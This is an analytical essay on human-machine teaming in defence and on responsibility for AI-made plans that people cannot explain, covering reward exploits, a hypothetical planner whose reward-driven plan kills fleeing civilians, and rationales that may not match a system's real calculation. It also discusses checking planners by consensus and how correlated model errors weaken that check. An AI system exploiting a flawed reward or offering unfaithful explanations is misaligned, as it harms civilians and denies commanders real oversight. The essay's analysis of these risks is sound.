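# Human-machine teams in defence and responsibility for machine-made strategies that people do not understand

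## Human-machine teams, machine-made rules and kinds of responsibility

A human-machine team is a group of people and AI systems that divide a task and adjust to each other while pursuing a shared goal. In a headquarters, the machine may sort drone footage or propose where a battalion should go. In the air, it may fly an uncrewed aircraft beside a crewed one. Armed forces hope that such teams will fight better than people or machines alone. But some of the machines learn how to act by trial and error, and the people working with them may be unable to tell whether a piece of advice is good, or explain why. That makes it harder to settle who is responsible when the advice leads to deaths.

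### What counts as a team

Official definitions are broad. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), a concept note meant to guide how British forces develop up to 2035, defines a team as the "effective integration" of humans, AI and robotics into warfighting systems that outperform an opponent. *From Tools to Teammates*, an occasional paper from the Australian Army's research centre, uses nearly the same wording, describing the effective integration of soldiers and autonomous systems. The Army's *Robotic and Autonomous Systems Strategy* (2020) adds that the teams will be physical and virtual, so a member need not have a physical form. In May 2024 the UK Government released a further note, unedited, as raw material for a later concept paper. In the division of labour it describes, people supply the context, goals and constraints, while machines process data, find patterns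 and generate recommendations.

The phrase "effective integration" in the British definition is too broad. *What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024), a study for the Swiss defence procurement agency, tests the definition on a case familiar from recent wars. An operator flies a drone, image-recognition software picks out a target, and the operator drops a charge on it or passes its position to the artillery. This fits the definition because a person, AI and a robot work well together, yet the software has no part in deciding who does what. According to the study, a real team needs communication in both directions, roles that shift as the work goes on, and a shared understanding of the task and of one another.

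They place existing systems on a line that runs from tool through collaborator to teammate. A remotely piloted surveillance drone is at the tool end. Project Maven, the Pentagon's software for flagging objects in surveillance footage, is a little further along, and the "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that flies with a crewed one, is further still. They place no existing system at the teammate end. That judgment dates from February 2024 and rests on what AI could do then, so it may be out of date. The standard is also open to dispute, since a human-factors expert they interviewed doubted that human teams are the right model for machines at all. It seems a reasonable compromise to require that people and machines adjust to each other, but not that the machines understand other minds.

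A tool, by contrast, does what its user directs and takes no part in dividing up the work. A decision-support system informs or recommends a decision that a person formally takes. It may be a tool or a member of a team, depending on how it and the person work together. The Atlantic Council's *Battlefield Applications for HMT* (2023) urges the Pentagon to widen its definition of teaming to include such software.

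An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This is essentially the Pentagon's definition. The British definition was for years far more demanding. In the lexicon of its 2018 note, the Ministry of Defence still required an autonomous system to understand "higher-level intent and direction". Hardly any machine could meet that requirement, which made it easy for the ministry to declare that it had no plans to develop autonomous weapons while accepting that the Phalanx, a ship's gun for shooting down missiles, was "very highly automated". In *Shifting definitions* (2018), the campaign group Article 36 welcomed signs in the same note that the ministry was loosening its position, and attributed them to pressure from parliament and civil society. The American definition is more useful because observers can check it against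 what a weapon does without first deciding what the weapon understands.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military AI often classify systems by a person's role in the "loop" that runs from finding a target to attacking it. The philosopher Thomas Simpson gives the usual definitions in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*. A human is in the loop when the system needs explicit authorisation before it attacks. A human is on the loop when the system can act without authorisation but someone monitors it and can stop it or change what it does. A human is out of the loop (Simpson writes "off") when the system selects and attacks targets with no one supervising.

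The same weapon can move between these positions. An operator of the Phalanx may approve each burst of fire that the system recommends, or set it to fire freely at targets between 1.5 and 5.5 kilometres away and watch the conditions. A decision-support system keeps a human in the loop by design, because a commander has to adopt its advice before anything happens. The labels show only who has the power to approve or halt an action, not how much that person understands. The Ministry of Defence warned that an AI which filters information until only one option looks rational produces the "illusion of a human made decision".

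### Written rules and learned ones

Older military automation runs on rules that people wrote. In the British lexicon, an automated system follows a predefined set of rules, and anyone who knows the rules can predict the output. Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, can track and target missiles and aircraft automatically. People set the conditions for this in advance, such as an object's speed and direction, so the conditions are there for people to read and argue about.

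Readable rules do not guarantee good outcomes. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew mistook for an attacking military aircraft, killing all 290 people on board. But investigators can examine written rules afterwards, alongside the sensor records and the crew's testimony.

A learning system has no such text. Its designers specify a goal and a training procedure, and the procedure produces the behaviour. The clearest examples come from board games, where a program can learn by self-play, that is, by playing against itself. It needs a policy, which is a rule giving the probability of each possible move in every position, and a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Training then goes roughly as follows:

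1. The policy begins close to random.
2. The program plays a full game against a copy of itself, using the policy and a search through likely continuations to pick each move.
3. The result yields a reward, say +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. The training procedure adjusts the policy, so that moves which the search favoured and which led to wins become more probable in similar positions.
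5. The adjusted policy plays both sides of the next games, and the cycle repeats.

In symbols, the procedure searches for

π* = arg max over π of E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T | π]

where π is a policy, r₁ to r_T are the rewards at each step up to the last, and E is the average over all the games that could follow from playing by π. In words: find the policy with the highest expected total reward. In practice training finds a good policy and carries no guarantee that it is the best one.

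In Go, the board game in which two players place stones to surround territory, the program receives a reward only at the end, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If p is the chance of winning, the expected total is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so a policy that maximises reward maximises the chance of winning, regardless of the margin. In Simpson's example, the program chooses between an 89% chance of a crushing win and a 90% chance of a narrow one. The expected rewards are 0.78 and 0.80, so it takes the narrow win. Many human players would choose the crushing win, partly because a big lead is a useful sign that they are winning and partly because they enjoy it. A person had to choose between this design and an equally possible one that also scored the margin.

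No one could have written out the right move for every position in chess or Go. Simpson cites an estimate that a typical game of chess offers about 35 moves at each turn and lasts 80 turns, which gives about 10¹²³ possible games. For Go the figures are 250 and 150, which gives about 10³⁶⁰. By comparison, the universe holds about 10⁸⁰ atoms. AlphaGo, a program by the company DeepMind, learned first from records of human games and then from self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human records, played itself 4.9 million times and beat AlphaGo by 100 games to nil. According to the Ministry of Defence, AlphaZero, a more general version, learned chess in the same way and reached the highest level in four hours.

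### Move 37 and the head-on attack

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones. Players call this a shoulder hit and normally make it closer to the edge. Commentators thought the move was strange. Fan Hui, the European champion, who was judging the match, recalled his reaction as "it's just bad; we don't know why; it's just bad." AlphaGo calculated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would have played the move.

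AlphaGo won the game and took the match four to one. Later commentary treated move 37 as the turning point, though some observers thought the game stayed level for a good while after it. Lee called the move creative and beautiful. Simpson calls this quality "unpredictable brilliance". Expert observers did not predict the move, and even with the stone on the board they did not see what it would do.

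The nearest military parallel is the AlphaDogfight trials, a set of simulated dogfights that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran in 2020. The winning program beat a human fighter pilot five to nil. Simpson, drawing on the defence analyst Paul Scharre, reports that the AI strongly preferred to fire while the two aircraft flew straight at each other. Human pilots try to shoot from behind, because a head-on shot leaves only a split second to aim, when they are mostly trying not to collide. Simpson adds that training rules forbid the head-on shot because of the danger, though he relies on Scharre for this and cites no training manual. The simulator win does not show how the program would perform in a real aircraft.

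### Three ways to "invent a rule"

It is tempting to say of both cases that the machine invented its own rules. The phrase covers at least three different things.

One is a new move within fixed rules. Move 37 was legal, and any Go player could have made it, but it broke a habit that players had built up over generations. The head-on gun attack is similar, if the report is right. The ban on it protects pilots in training and is not a law of aerodynamics, and a program that never received the ban did not defy it.

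Another is a machine-made rule, meaning a learned decision rule that no one wrote. It is a pattern in how the system acts across many cases, so a single move cannot show it. Simpson lists some that observers have noticed from outside. Libratus, a poker program, habitually makes bets that good players consider poor tactics, and AlphaZero will give up its queen for an advantage in position that helps it only much later. Machine-made rules can also be mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes a program that learns to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which the wolves stand in snow and the huskies in towns. The program may learn to detect snow instead, a rule no one wanted, and would then mistake a wolf in a town for a husky.

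The remaining sense is an exploit, in which the system scores well because of a flaw in the reward or the simulator. An exploit cannot be told from a brilliant move by its score alone. Suppose a war simulator has a gap in its terrain file, so guns can fire through one hill. A program trained on it for long enough may well find the gap and build plans around it that will win in simulation but fail in real combat. A flawed reward is worse in one respect, because the resulting plan can also succeed in the real world, in a way its designers would have ruled out had they thought of it.

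### Opacity, unpredictability and novelty

People who call a system a "black box" often confuse three properties that can occur separately. A system is opaque when people cannot say why it gave the output it gave, and unpredictable when they cannot say beforehand what it will do. An output is novel when competent people would not have chosen it.

The Ministry of Defence lists understanding how a system works and anticipating how it will behave as separate grounds for trusting it. An image classifier may give the same photograph the same label every time even though no one can say which features decide the label, so it is opaque but, for that photograph, entirely predictable. Anyone can read the code that makes a decoy drone turn left or right at random, but no one can predict its next turn. The UK Government observes in its 2024 note that people with access to the source code may still fail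 to foresee the outputs, because AI agents keep showing new behaviour as they interact with the world and with each other.

A machine's strategy can be novel without being mysterious. Simpson imagines a system that recommends sending a tank into streets where an army would normally send infantry. The system may have calculated that enemy infantry are almost certainly absent, and that only a tank is fast and powerful enough to dislodge the enemy from a crucial bridge. An officer who saw that reasoning would find the plan unusual but perfectly clear. Without the reasoning, the order would look reckless. New strategies also become familiar over time, as happened when Go players took up moves that the programs had found.

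### Four kinds of responsibility

"Who is responsible?" can likewise mean several things. Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind, since it requires only that a person contributed to the outcome, and many people usually have it. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients, three of whom eventually died. Software errors, weak testing, a bad interface and slack follow-up of accident reports all contributed. The researchers who analysed the case found it hard to blame any single person.

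On most accounts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who contributed to an outcome deserves blame for it only if they had some control over it, were able to know what might follow, and were free to act otherwise. Machines that learn make the knowledge condition the hardest to meet. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that they create a "responsibility gap", in which a harm warrants blame but no one can fairly be blamed for it.

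Legal liability is what a court will impose on a person or an organisation under the law in force. Someone can be liable without being to blame, since some laws make a manufacturer pay for a defect that it could not have found, and plenty of blameworthy conduct breaks no law. Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome to others and to bear the consequences they impose. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum contrasted it with liability in the 1990s. People tend to stop looking for a liable party once they have found one, and then nobody else has to answer for the result, whereas accountability extends to everyone who contributed to it.

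These distinctions allow Simpson to hold both that some person or body is always responsible for a killing by an autonomous weapon and that there may be such killings for which no one is to blame.

### The road case

In a hypothetical case, a planning system trained in simulation advises a commander to cut the electricity in one district and hold back a battalion. The plan wins 90 of 100 simulated battles, and no one can say why. The commander approves it. The plan works because civilians flee the district and block the road that the enemy needs, and many of the civilians die.

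The planner is a decision-support system with the commander in the loop, and no autonomous weapon is involved. No one who sees the planner's advice understands it. People could predict its success, at least in the simulator, but not how it would succeed.

The commander can conclude less from 90 wins in 100 simulated battles than it might seem. If the battles were independent trials, the plan's true rate of winning in the simulator is probably between about 83% and 94%. That range accounts for chance variation, but not for the possibility that the simulator misrepresents the enemy or the district. The figure also counts only wins. If the reward is +1 for any victory, a victory with no dead civilians scores the same as one with two thousand, so training does not favour the first.

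The planner may contain a machine-made rule that links a dark district to a blocked road. Whether that rule is also an exploit depends on what the designers intended. If they wanted victories within the laws of war but based the reward only on victories, the planner exploited a flaw in the reward, and the flaw carried over into the real battle.

The commander, the people who set the reward, those who built the simulator and those who cleared the system for use all have some causal responsibility. Blame is harder to assign. The commander could have refused but did not know about the road. The designers could have made civilian deaths count against a plan but had never heard of this district. An inquiry could call all of them to account, and a court might find none of them liable, or only the commander. Much depends on what the commander could have foreseen. People may well leave a district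 that loses its power in the middle of a battle, and the case does not specify whether anyone on the staff asked where they would go.

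## Why armed forces expect human-machine teams to fight better

An army would give the commander in the road case a planner that nobody can explain only if it expected to win more battles with one. Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* that people generally do better at creative exploration and tasks that depend on context, while machines often do better at tasks that require huge volumes of data, precision, speed or constant repetition. If each does what it does best, the pair should outperform either alone. Their guide was produced jointly by RUSI, a British defence think tank, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American non-profit. It draws on three expert workshops, a literature review and some consultations, so it is a good record of what informed people expected, but it contains no measurements of how such teams perform.

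### More data and more plans

Modern forces collect far more information than a staff can read. Commercial datasets, open sources and reports from civilians now add to what military sensors collect, and Kaushal and colleagues note that strategic intelligence failures usually come from too much information rather than too little. They give the example of low-frequency active sonar, which can detect a submarine at very long range but raises so many false alarms that a crew cannot rely on it alone. Software that learned to filter out the false alarms would make an old sensor useful without any change to the hardware. Nurkin and Siegel (2023), in the Atlantic Council study *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, also hope that software will find connections that analysts did not know were there.

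Planning should improve too. A machine can draft more courses of action than a staff could in the same time, update them with new intelligence and simulate how each would turn out. The staff can then be smaller, so a unit that has lost contact with its headquarters could still plan for itself. Kaushal and colleagues think China's People's Liberation Army wants to use similar software for nearly the opposite purpose, to let theatre commanders control tactical formations directly. They do not claim to know which approach will win.

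Having more plans helps only if the comparison between them is sound, and ranking them by simulated victories would still leave out the civilians in the road case.

Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, argues that AI redistributes cognition, and that people who describe it as faster staff work miss this larger change. Machines take over much of the sorting and matching, and may suggest explanations, while the staff spends less time assembling a picture of the situation and more time testing what it means. Knowledge then comes from the whole arrangement of people, models, screens and data, and no single officer holds it.

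In Pfaff's invented example, sensors detect a group of armoured vehicles in a valley, and a model flags their spacing as too wide for defence and too irregular for attack. Soldiers in the operations centre guess that the formation is a feint or is protecting something valuable, such as air defences. They set the model to look for radio signals or supply vehicles that would fit either guess. The model also checks older reports for a precedent, and the soldiers revise their explanation as evidence arrives. Pfaff calls this abductive reasoning, which moves from a surprising observation to a plausible explanation and then tests it. In the older process, separate staff sections would have had to match the same clues by hand, and might have dismissed the spacing as noise, though Pfaff admits that this picture of the older process is a deliberate straw man. The example explains the mechanism well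 enough but does not show how often it works.

### One operator, many vehicles

At present it usually takes many people to run one platform, such as a ship. Kaushal and colleagues expect the ratio to reverse in some roles. They cite OFFSET, a DARPA programme that aimed to let a small infantry team control up to 250 air and ground vehicles. Robotics researchers have a formula for how far this can go. They call the number of robots that one person can effectively control the "fan-out", and estimate it as

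fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

Neglect time (NT) is how long the operator can ignore a robot before its performance falls below a set threshold. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to bring the performance back up. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* uses neglect time to measure a robot's autonomy.

Suppose a drone can fly unattended for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of an operator's attention. An operator who moves straight from one drone to the next can serve (9 + 1) / 1 = 10 drones before the first needs attention again.

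The number of drones one operator can manage, or fan-out, falls quickly when events speed up. If instructions go out of date after 2 minutes and each interaction takes 1 minute, the fan-out is (2 + 1) / 1 = 3. If confusion also lengthens each interaction to 2 minutes, it is (2 + 2) / 2 = 2. An operator who was comfortable with ten drones on patrol can now manage only two. A rule that a person must approve every shot adds more interactions when the operator has the least time for them.

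If each interaction takes one minute, a lone operator with 250 vehicles would need each vehicle to manage by itself for 249 minutes, more than four hours. Five operators with 50 vehicles each would still need each vehicle to manage for 49 minutes. One operator commanding ten groups of 25 would need each group to manage for only 9 minutes, provided that the vehicles in each group can coordinate without help. So most of the promised increase in vehicles per operator has to come from the vehicles' own software.

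*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* makes clear that the formula was meant for identical vehicles that work independently, and researchers disagree about whether it overestimates or underestimates how many robots one operator can manage. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* finds that the largest manageable team always equals or exceeds the fan-out, probably because robots need help at uneven intervals, so extra ones can fill the operator's idle time. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, contend that the usual models overestimate capacity. They distinguish how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator believes it can. If an anxious operator checks every four minutes on a drone that can work alone for nine, the fan-out is five, however good the drone is. That correction seems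 more relevant to war, because a delay that wastes a little time in a survey could mean losing a robot under fire.

### Moving people out of danger

Military writers call a machine "attritable" if it is cheap enough to risk losing. With enough such machines, Kaushal and colleagues expect commanders to attempt manoeuvres they would now rule out, because most of the losses would be machines. They compare this with the Second World War, when the British alone lost 2,700 Sherman tanks on the Western Front. No one thought a Sherman disposable, but an army could accept losing one far more readily than losing a modern tank. Another argument is that attritable machines would strengthen deterrence. An opponent may believe that Britain and the United States will give up a distant war once enough of their soldiers have died, and machines that take the losses would undermine that belief.

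Advocates acknowledge limits to this argument. Nurkin and Siegel note that even an attritable system and its payload can be worth several million dollars, and Kaushal and colleagues add that a machine good enough for an important task may be too expensive to risk. If a force depends heavily on a few operators, the enemy also has a reason to attack them away from the battlefield, as Iraqi forces did in 1991 when they fired a missile at an American barracks in Saudi Arabia. The expected protection also extends only to a force's own people. Kaushal and colleagues suggest that forces may respond to better sensors by hiding missiles and drone launchers in ordinary containers, which would put more civilians at risk.

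### Tactics no one had considered

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes two programmes that set out to find a military equivalent of AlphaGo's move 37. DARPA's Gamebreaker, launched in 2020, used AI systems to look for imbalances and exploitable rules in commercial games such as *StarCraft II*, in the hope of finding strategies that human commanders might overlook. GhostPlay, backed by a research centre of the German armed forces, simulates air defence. One AI may direct an attacking drone swarm while another tries to organise the defence in real time.

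The claimed advantage comes largely from practice, because a machine can fight millions of simulated battles, far more than any officer has time for. Wood and colleagues warn that the same training can make the results impossible to explain or predict, which they see as both a danger and part of the appeal.

Gamebreaker's method also invites exploits, since a loophole in *StarCraft II* is worth nothing to an army unless actual war has the same one.

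### What people are supposed to add

Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from John Kay and Mervyn King's book *Radical Uncertainty*. A puzzle, such as identifying a vehicle or matching a signal to a known transmitter, has a right answer, and more data and computing power often help find it. Mysteries include what the enemy intends, whether something is a deception, and what the fight is for. More data may not resolve them, and a commander may never learn whether the answer was right. Pfaff would use machines mainly for puzzles and leave judgement, priorities and responsibility to people.

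In its 2024 note, the UK Government likewise left goals, context and constraints to people. Pfaff also leaves people to judge how much risk to accept. The constraints include legal and moral limits, which a force can set through rules of engagement. In an example from Kaushal and colleagues, operators send a drone into contested airspace under specific rules, and how the drone classifies targets then affects what the operators do next.

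The division of work between people and machines is less clear than it sounds, because a planner's ranking of ten options already depends on some view of what matters. Pfaff also accepts that AI shapes what people notice and how plausible they find it. In the road case, the staff are responsible for asking where the residents would go. They can ask this without knowing how the planner works, but they must think of the question even though nothing on the screen prompts it.

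### Three teams in late 2026

Nurkin and Siegel report that in 2023 the US Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting was using war games to explore how large language models, which are trained on text to produce more text, could help planning staff. The models connected layers of information, from a region's economic relationships to conditions in a single country. Planners used the results to refine possible courses of action and to understand the adversary better. Nurkin and Siegel thought it was too early to rely heavily on the models, because they made things up.

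American policy has since changed considerably. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. One of its projects, GenAI.mil, is to give three million civilian and military staff access to leading commercial models. Another, Agent Network, covers AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The strategy required a first demonstration to users by July 2026. It describes Agent Network as development and experimentation, which falls well short of a planner that every headquarters can rely on. The department also wants the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release, so a staff that had just learned one model's weaknesses might soon have to start again with another.

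An intelligence and targeting cell in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps is further along. Pfaff, drawing on a 2024 Georgetown University report, writes that it runs the corps's fire support with 20 people, far fewer than the same work took during the Iraq War. The cell combines three layers of data: slow-changing material such as maps and policy, operational intelligence about the campaign, and live feeds from sensors and weapons. Software classifies images, matches signals and proposes likely targets. The soldiers test those proposals and set priorities, the commander decides, and reports on the effect of each strike are added to the data. The Army is extending the approach through its Next Generation Command and Control programme. By August 2026 its Ivy Sting exercises had grown from one firing system linked to one command node to three systems linked to six nodes, and the Army plans to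 add more sensors, logistics and casualty evacuation.

The third team is a crewed fighter with uncrewed aircraft. In the usual concept, the pilot assigns tasks to a handful of them, and they fly ahead to scout, jam, strike or draw fire that reveals enemy air defences. The US Air Force calls them collaborative combat aircraft. In June 2026 it awarded the first production contracts, to General Atomics for the FQ-42A and to Anduril for the FQ-44A, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). The Air Force hopes to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in the long run. It ordered the aircraft before choosing a main supplier for the software that will fly them. Three companies are competing to write the first software, and the Air Force plans to choose the main supplier by summer 2027.

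In October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a prototype FQ-44A drone in flight. The pilot gave high-level directives, and the drone's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). The Air Force did not disclose what the tasks were or whose software performed them (Airforce Technology, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). In December, General Atomics' prototype, the YFQ-42, launched a missile from its internal bay (Singsit, 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*). A human operator keeps sole authority to release weapons, according to *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026), an article on the investment site Primary Ignition. The October flight paired one pilot with one drone, but the hoped-for advantage depends on a pilot managing several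 while also flying a fighter in combat.

### The argument from competition

A fear of falling behind motivates these programmes. Nurkin and Siegel write that modern militaries must adopt human-machine teaming or risk losing their advantage to competitors that use AI well. A side that sees more, plans faster and can tolerate losing its machines may beat an opponent whose officers are just as good.

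The Department of War has issued orders based on this argument. According to its strategy, military AI is a race in which "speed wins", and "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The department wants an "AI-first" force and has set up seven leading projects with monthly progress reports. A new board can waive any requirement not set by statute, and officials should remove "blockers" in areas that include testing and certification. The department will review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.

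The competitive argument is a strong reason not to refuse all such help, but a much weaker reason to hurry, because it assumes that the gains are real, and a force that skips testing will struggle to tell whether they are. Other advocates do not share the department's faith in speed. Kaushal and colleagues want commanders to control the tempo and accelerate only where that helps, and Pfaff thinks the advantage comes from adapting faster than the enemy. Kaushal and colleagues also expect no lasting technological lead over China, so the advantage would go to whichever organisation uses similar machines better. They note that in Ukraine each side has slightly altered the GPS coordinates in the other's systems, and those who spotted the error early have been the ones to succeed. A force that adopts software in a hurry and never learns how it fails could therefore lose to one that adopts it more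 slowly.

### A bias towards what can be counted

In RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* (2025), the defence analyst Peter Layton argues that these teams may change how armies fight for the worse. In manoeuvre warfare, an army tries to shock enemy commanders until their will to resist collapses, and has to judge qualitatively what will shock them. In positional warfare, it puts forces where the enemy has to attack at a disadvantage, then destroys the enemy's people and equipment faster than they can be replaced. Those losses can be counted and modelled, so a staff that leans on AI will drift towards attrition without choosing it. If both sides do so, the war may stagnate.

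Layton's evidence is thin. The war in Ukraine became more positional in 2023, when Ukrainian forces came to use the Delta decision-support system widely, but Layton calls the connection "conceivable, but unprovable". He also cites Israel's Lavender system in Gaza, where foot soldiers were quicker to locate than senior commanders and came to make up most of the target lists. That fits his theory, but it would also fit a deliberate policy of attacking foot soldiers.

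The mechanism is plausible, but Layton goes too far in calling the preference for positional warfare inherent in the machine. AlphaZero is a counterexample, since it sometimes gave up its queen because its reward depended on the result and not the pieces. The planner in the road case also wins by making frightened civilians flee, which does not depend on counting tanks. The reward and the simulator that designers build limit what a planner can discover. If simulated soldiers never panic, a plan to make them panic earns no reward, and fear is much harder to model than ammunition. Designers who model what they have data on may well produce a planner with the bias that Layton describes. The staff would have trouble noticing this bias, because plans that relied on surprise would appear at the bottom of the list.

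## Whether to act on a plan that no one can explain

In 2019 the US Army War College, which educates future generals, held a conference on how advice from AI could change command. Breaking Defense's *How AI Could Change The Art Of War* reports that one question was especially painful for the soldiers there. If an officer has the final authority to approve a plan but cannot understand it, is that officer really in command? Participants wondered whether the AI would be in charge instead, or the people who programmed it, or those who set the variables in its utility function (the formula it uses to rank outcomes). They reached no final answer.

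Several participants thought that such plans would undermine some traditional principles of war, the rules of thumb that military academies teach. One is to keep plans simple so that they survive miscommunication and chaos, but robots can carry out complicated orders without forgetting them. Another is to pursue a single clear objective, but an algorithm can weigh many objectives against each other if someone specifies how much each one matters relative to the others. For example, an officer might have to state how many American soldiers' deaths to accept to save 100 civilians. Nobody gave the planner in the road case such a figure.

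People may be unable to understand a plan even when every step of the calculation is on paper. One expert told the conference that an AI can print a proof that its plan is the best available, assuming its information is correct. But the proof is a search tree too big for any person to read. Another participant asked at what point an officer should stop trying to understand the plan and "hit the I-believe button".

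### The case for acting without an explanation

Andrew Hill, a War College professor and one of the conference's lead organisers, later wrote *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) with Dustin Blair, an Army officer. They argue that commanders can have good grounds to act on plans they do not understand. They start from three premises. First, advanced AI will far surpass people at strategy in some complex domains, because it finds patterns in masses of data and can practise against itself without human habits. Second, the more creative its plan is, the less a commander will understand it at first sight. Third, in the time available, no explanation can fully convey why the system chose that plan. Commanders must therefore either act on advice they do not understand or reject it and risk losing to an enemy who accepts such advice.

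Hill and Blair's main illustration is Ulysses S. Grant's 1863 campaign against Vicksburg in the American Civil War. Grant proposed to take the city from the rear by marching his army deep into enemy territory and abandoning its supply lines. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman expected defeat, and thought an enemy would gladly manoeuvre for a year to put Grant in that position. Sherman followed orders anyway, and Vicksburg fell. Hill and Blair expect AI plans to look to commanders much as Grant's plan looked to Sherman.

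The analogy is weaker than it seems, because Sherman understood the plan and thought it was a bad one, and Grant, the commander, understood it too. An officer who approves an unexplained plan has Grant's authority, but nobody on the staff can say what the plan depends on, as Grant could. Stories of genius also leave out the reckless plans that failed. Hill and Blair acknowledge the reversal of roles when they write that commanders would "become the agents" of the machine's strategies, which comes close to answering the conference's question with a no.

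### Skill in games and skill in war

Hill and Blair's evidence that machines are good at strategy comes largely from games. They cite AlphaGo's move 37, AlphaZero, and AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that mastered *StarCraft II* with strategies that surprised top players. Self-play works so well in games because the rules are complete, the simulated board is identical to the one in the match, and the program can start again after a loss. A war simulator relies on its designers' guesses about how enemies, civilians and weapons behave. A planner that runs millions of battles in it can work out what follows from those guesses, but gets no new information about the enemy.

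A little evidence comes from outside such games. On 23 December 2024 NSI, a national-security institute at George Mason University, ran a wargame about a crisis in the Taiwan Strait in which a human team and an AI each played the US National Security Council. According to NSI's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the people kept raising the stakes and signalling that they would confront China directly, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. The people also moved from answering immediate provocations to longer-term strategic concerns, while the AI's priorities hardly changed. Limiting the confrontation might be wiser in a real crisis, so the AI did not necessarily play worse, but its play does not look much like strategic genius. NSI found the AI's thinking broad and structured, had doubts about its reliability, and called for more wargames. One game from 2024 is also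 a poor guide to what current systems can do.

The claim that creative plans are hard to understand is only sometimes true. Grant's plan was creative, yet any officer could follow it, and Simpson's tank order makes sense once an officer sees the reasons for it. A more serious problem is that a plan can be baffling because it is bad. Suppose that a planner produces 1,000 plans, of which 20 are brilliant, 100 are seriously wrong and the rest are ordinary. The staff are baffled by 90% of the brilliant plans, 60% of the wrong ones and none of the ordinary ones. That makes 18 brilliant plans and 60 wrong ones, so fewer than one in four of the baffling plans is brilliant. These figures are invented, and neither I nor Hill and Blair have measured ones.

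Hill and Blair make a stronger point about explanations, warning that a system may offer a plausible rationale that has little to do with the calculation behind its plan. They compare this to a parent telling a child that Santa Claus brought the presents. Researchers can test whether some explanations match the underlying calculation, but they can hardly do so in the middle of a battle. Still, a staff can check a good deal about a plan without knowing how the machine arrived at it, such as whether the fuel will last or whether a bridge will bear the tanks.

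They also doubt that armies can solve the problem by training officers to be sceptical, because scepticism takes time. As evidence they cite a Carnegie Endowment study of a simulated Taiwan crisis in which, they write, leaders hesitated to act on AI recommendations. The study was more modest. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop in which technology and regional experts, not leaders, discussed a Chinese blockade of Taiwan and were offered a hypothetical AI assistant. The experts wanted to know the reasons for its recommendations before they trusted it, and they wanted to compare its advice with that of the people around the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh report no measurement of the delay, and they think a slower decision could be better if the assistant makes people consider more alternatives. They also worry that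 people would defer to the AI too much, and one expert compared having it at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger there.

### Checking one machine against another

Hill and Blair have given up on explanation as a reason to trust a plan, and instead borrow a rule from artillery. Gunners fire only when independently calculated firing solutions match within a set tolerance. "Calibration by consensus" applies the same rule to plans. Several independent AI agents, perhaps with different algorithms or training data, work on the same problem, and people can trust a plan if the agents converge on it.

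In "calibration by disagreement", people step in when AI agents disagree and look for a hidden bias, bad data or erratic behaviour in one of the models. The method copies gunners, who expect their first shots to miss and use the misses to correct their aim. Hill and Blair think that without such checks, human supervisors would either approve everything or slow the machines to human speed.

How much agreement is worth depends on whether the systems fail independently. Suppose that three systems are each wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong together is

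0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1% of cases. Now suppose that each system is still wrong 10% of the time, but a shared blind spot makes all three fail together in 5% of cases. Their remaining errors almost never coincide, so all three are wrong in about 5% of cases, fifty times as often as before.

A commander sees only that the systems agree. If three wrong systems always recommend the same wrong plan, a unanimous recommendation is wrong about one time in 730 when their errors are independent, and about one time in 17 when they share the blind spot. The check is still worth having, because a single system is wrong one time in ten, but it deserves far less confidence than it would if the errors were independent. The blind spot also reduces how often the systems disagree, from 27% of cases to about 14%, so a staff that judged sets of planners by how well they agreed would pick the set with the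 blind spot, which is the worse one.

### How often language models fail together

Language models' errors look more like the blind-spot case than the independent one. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. An army that bought those two models as independent checks on each other would almost never see them disagree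 when both were wrong.

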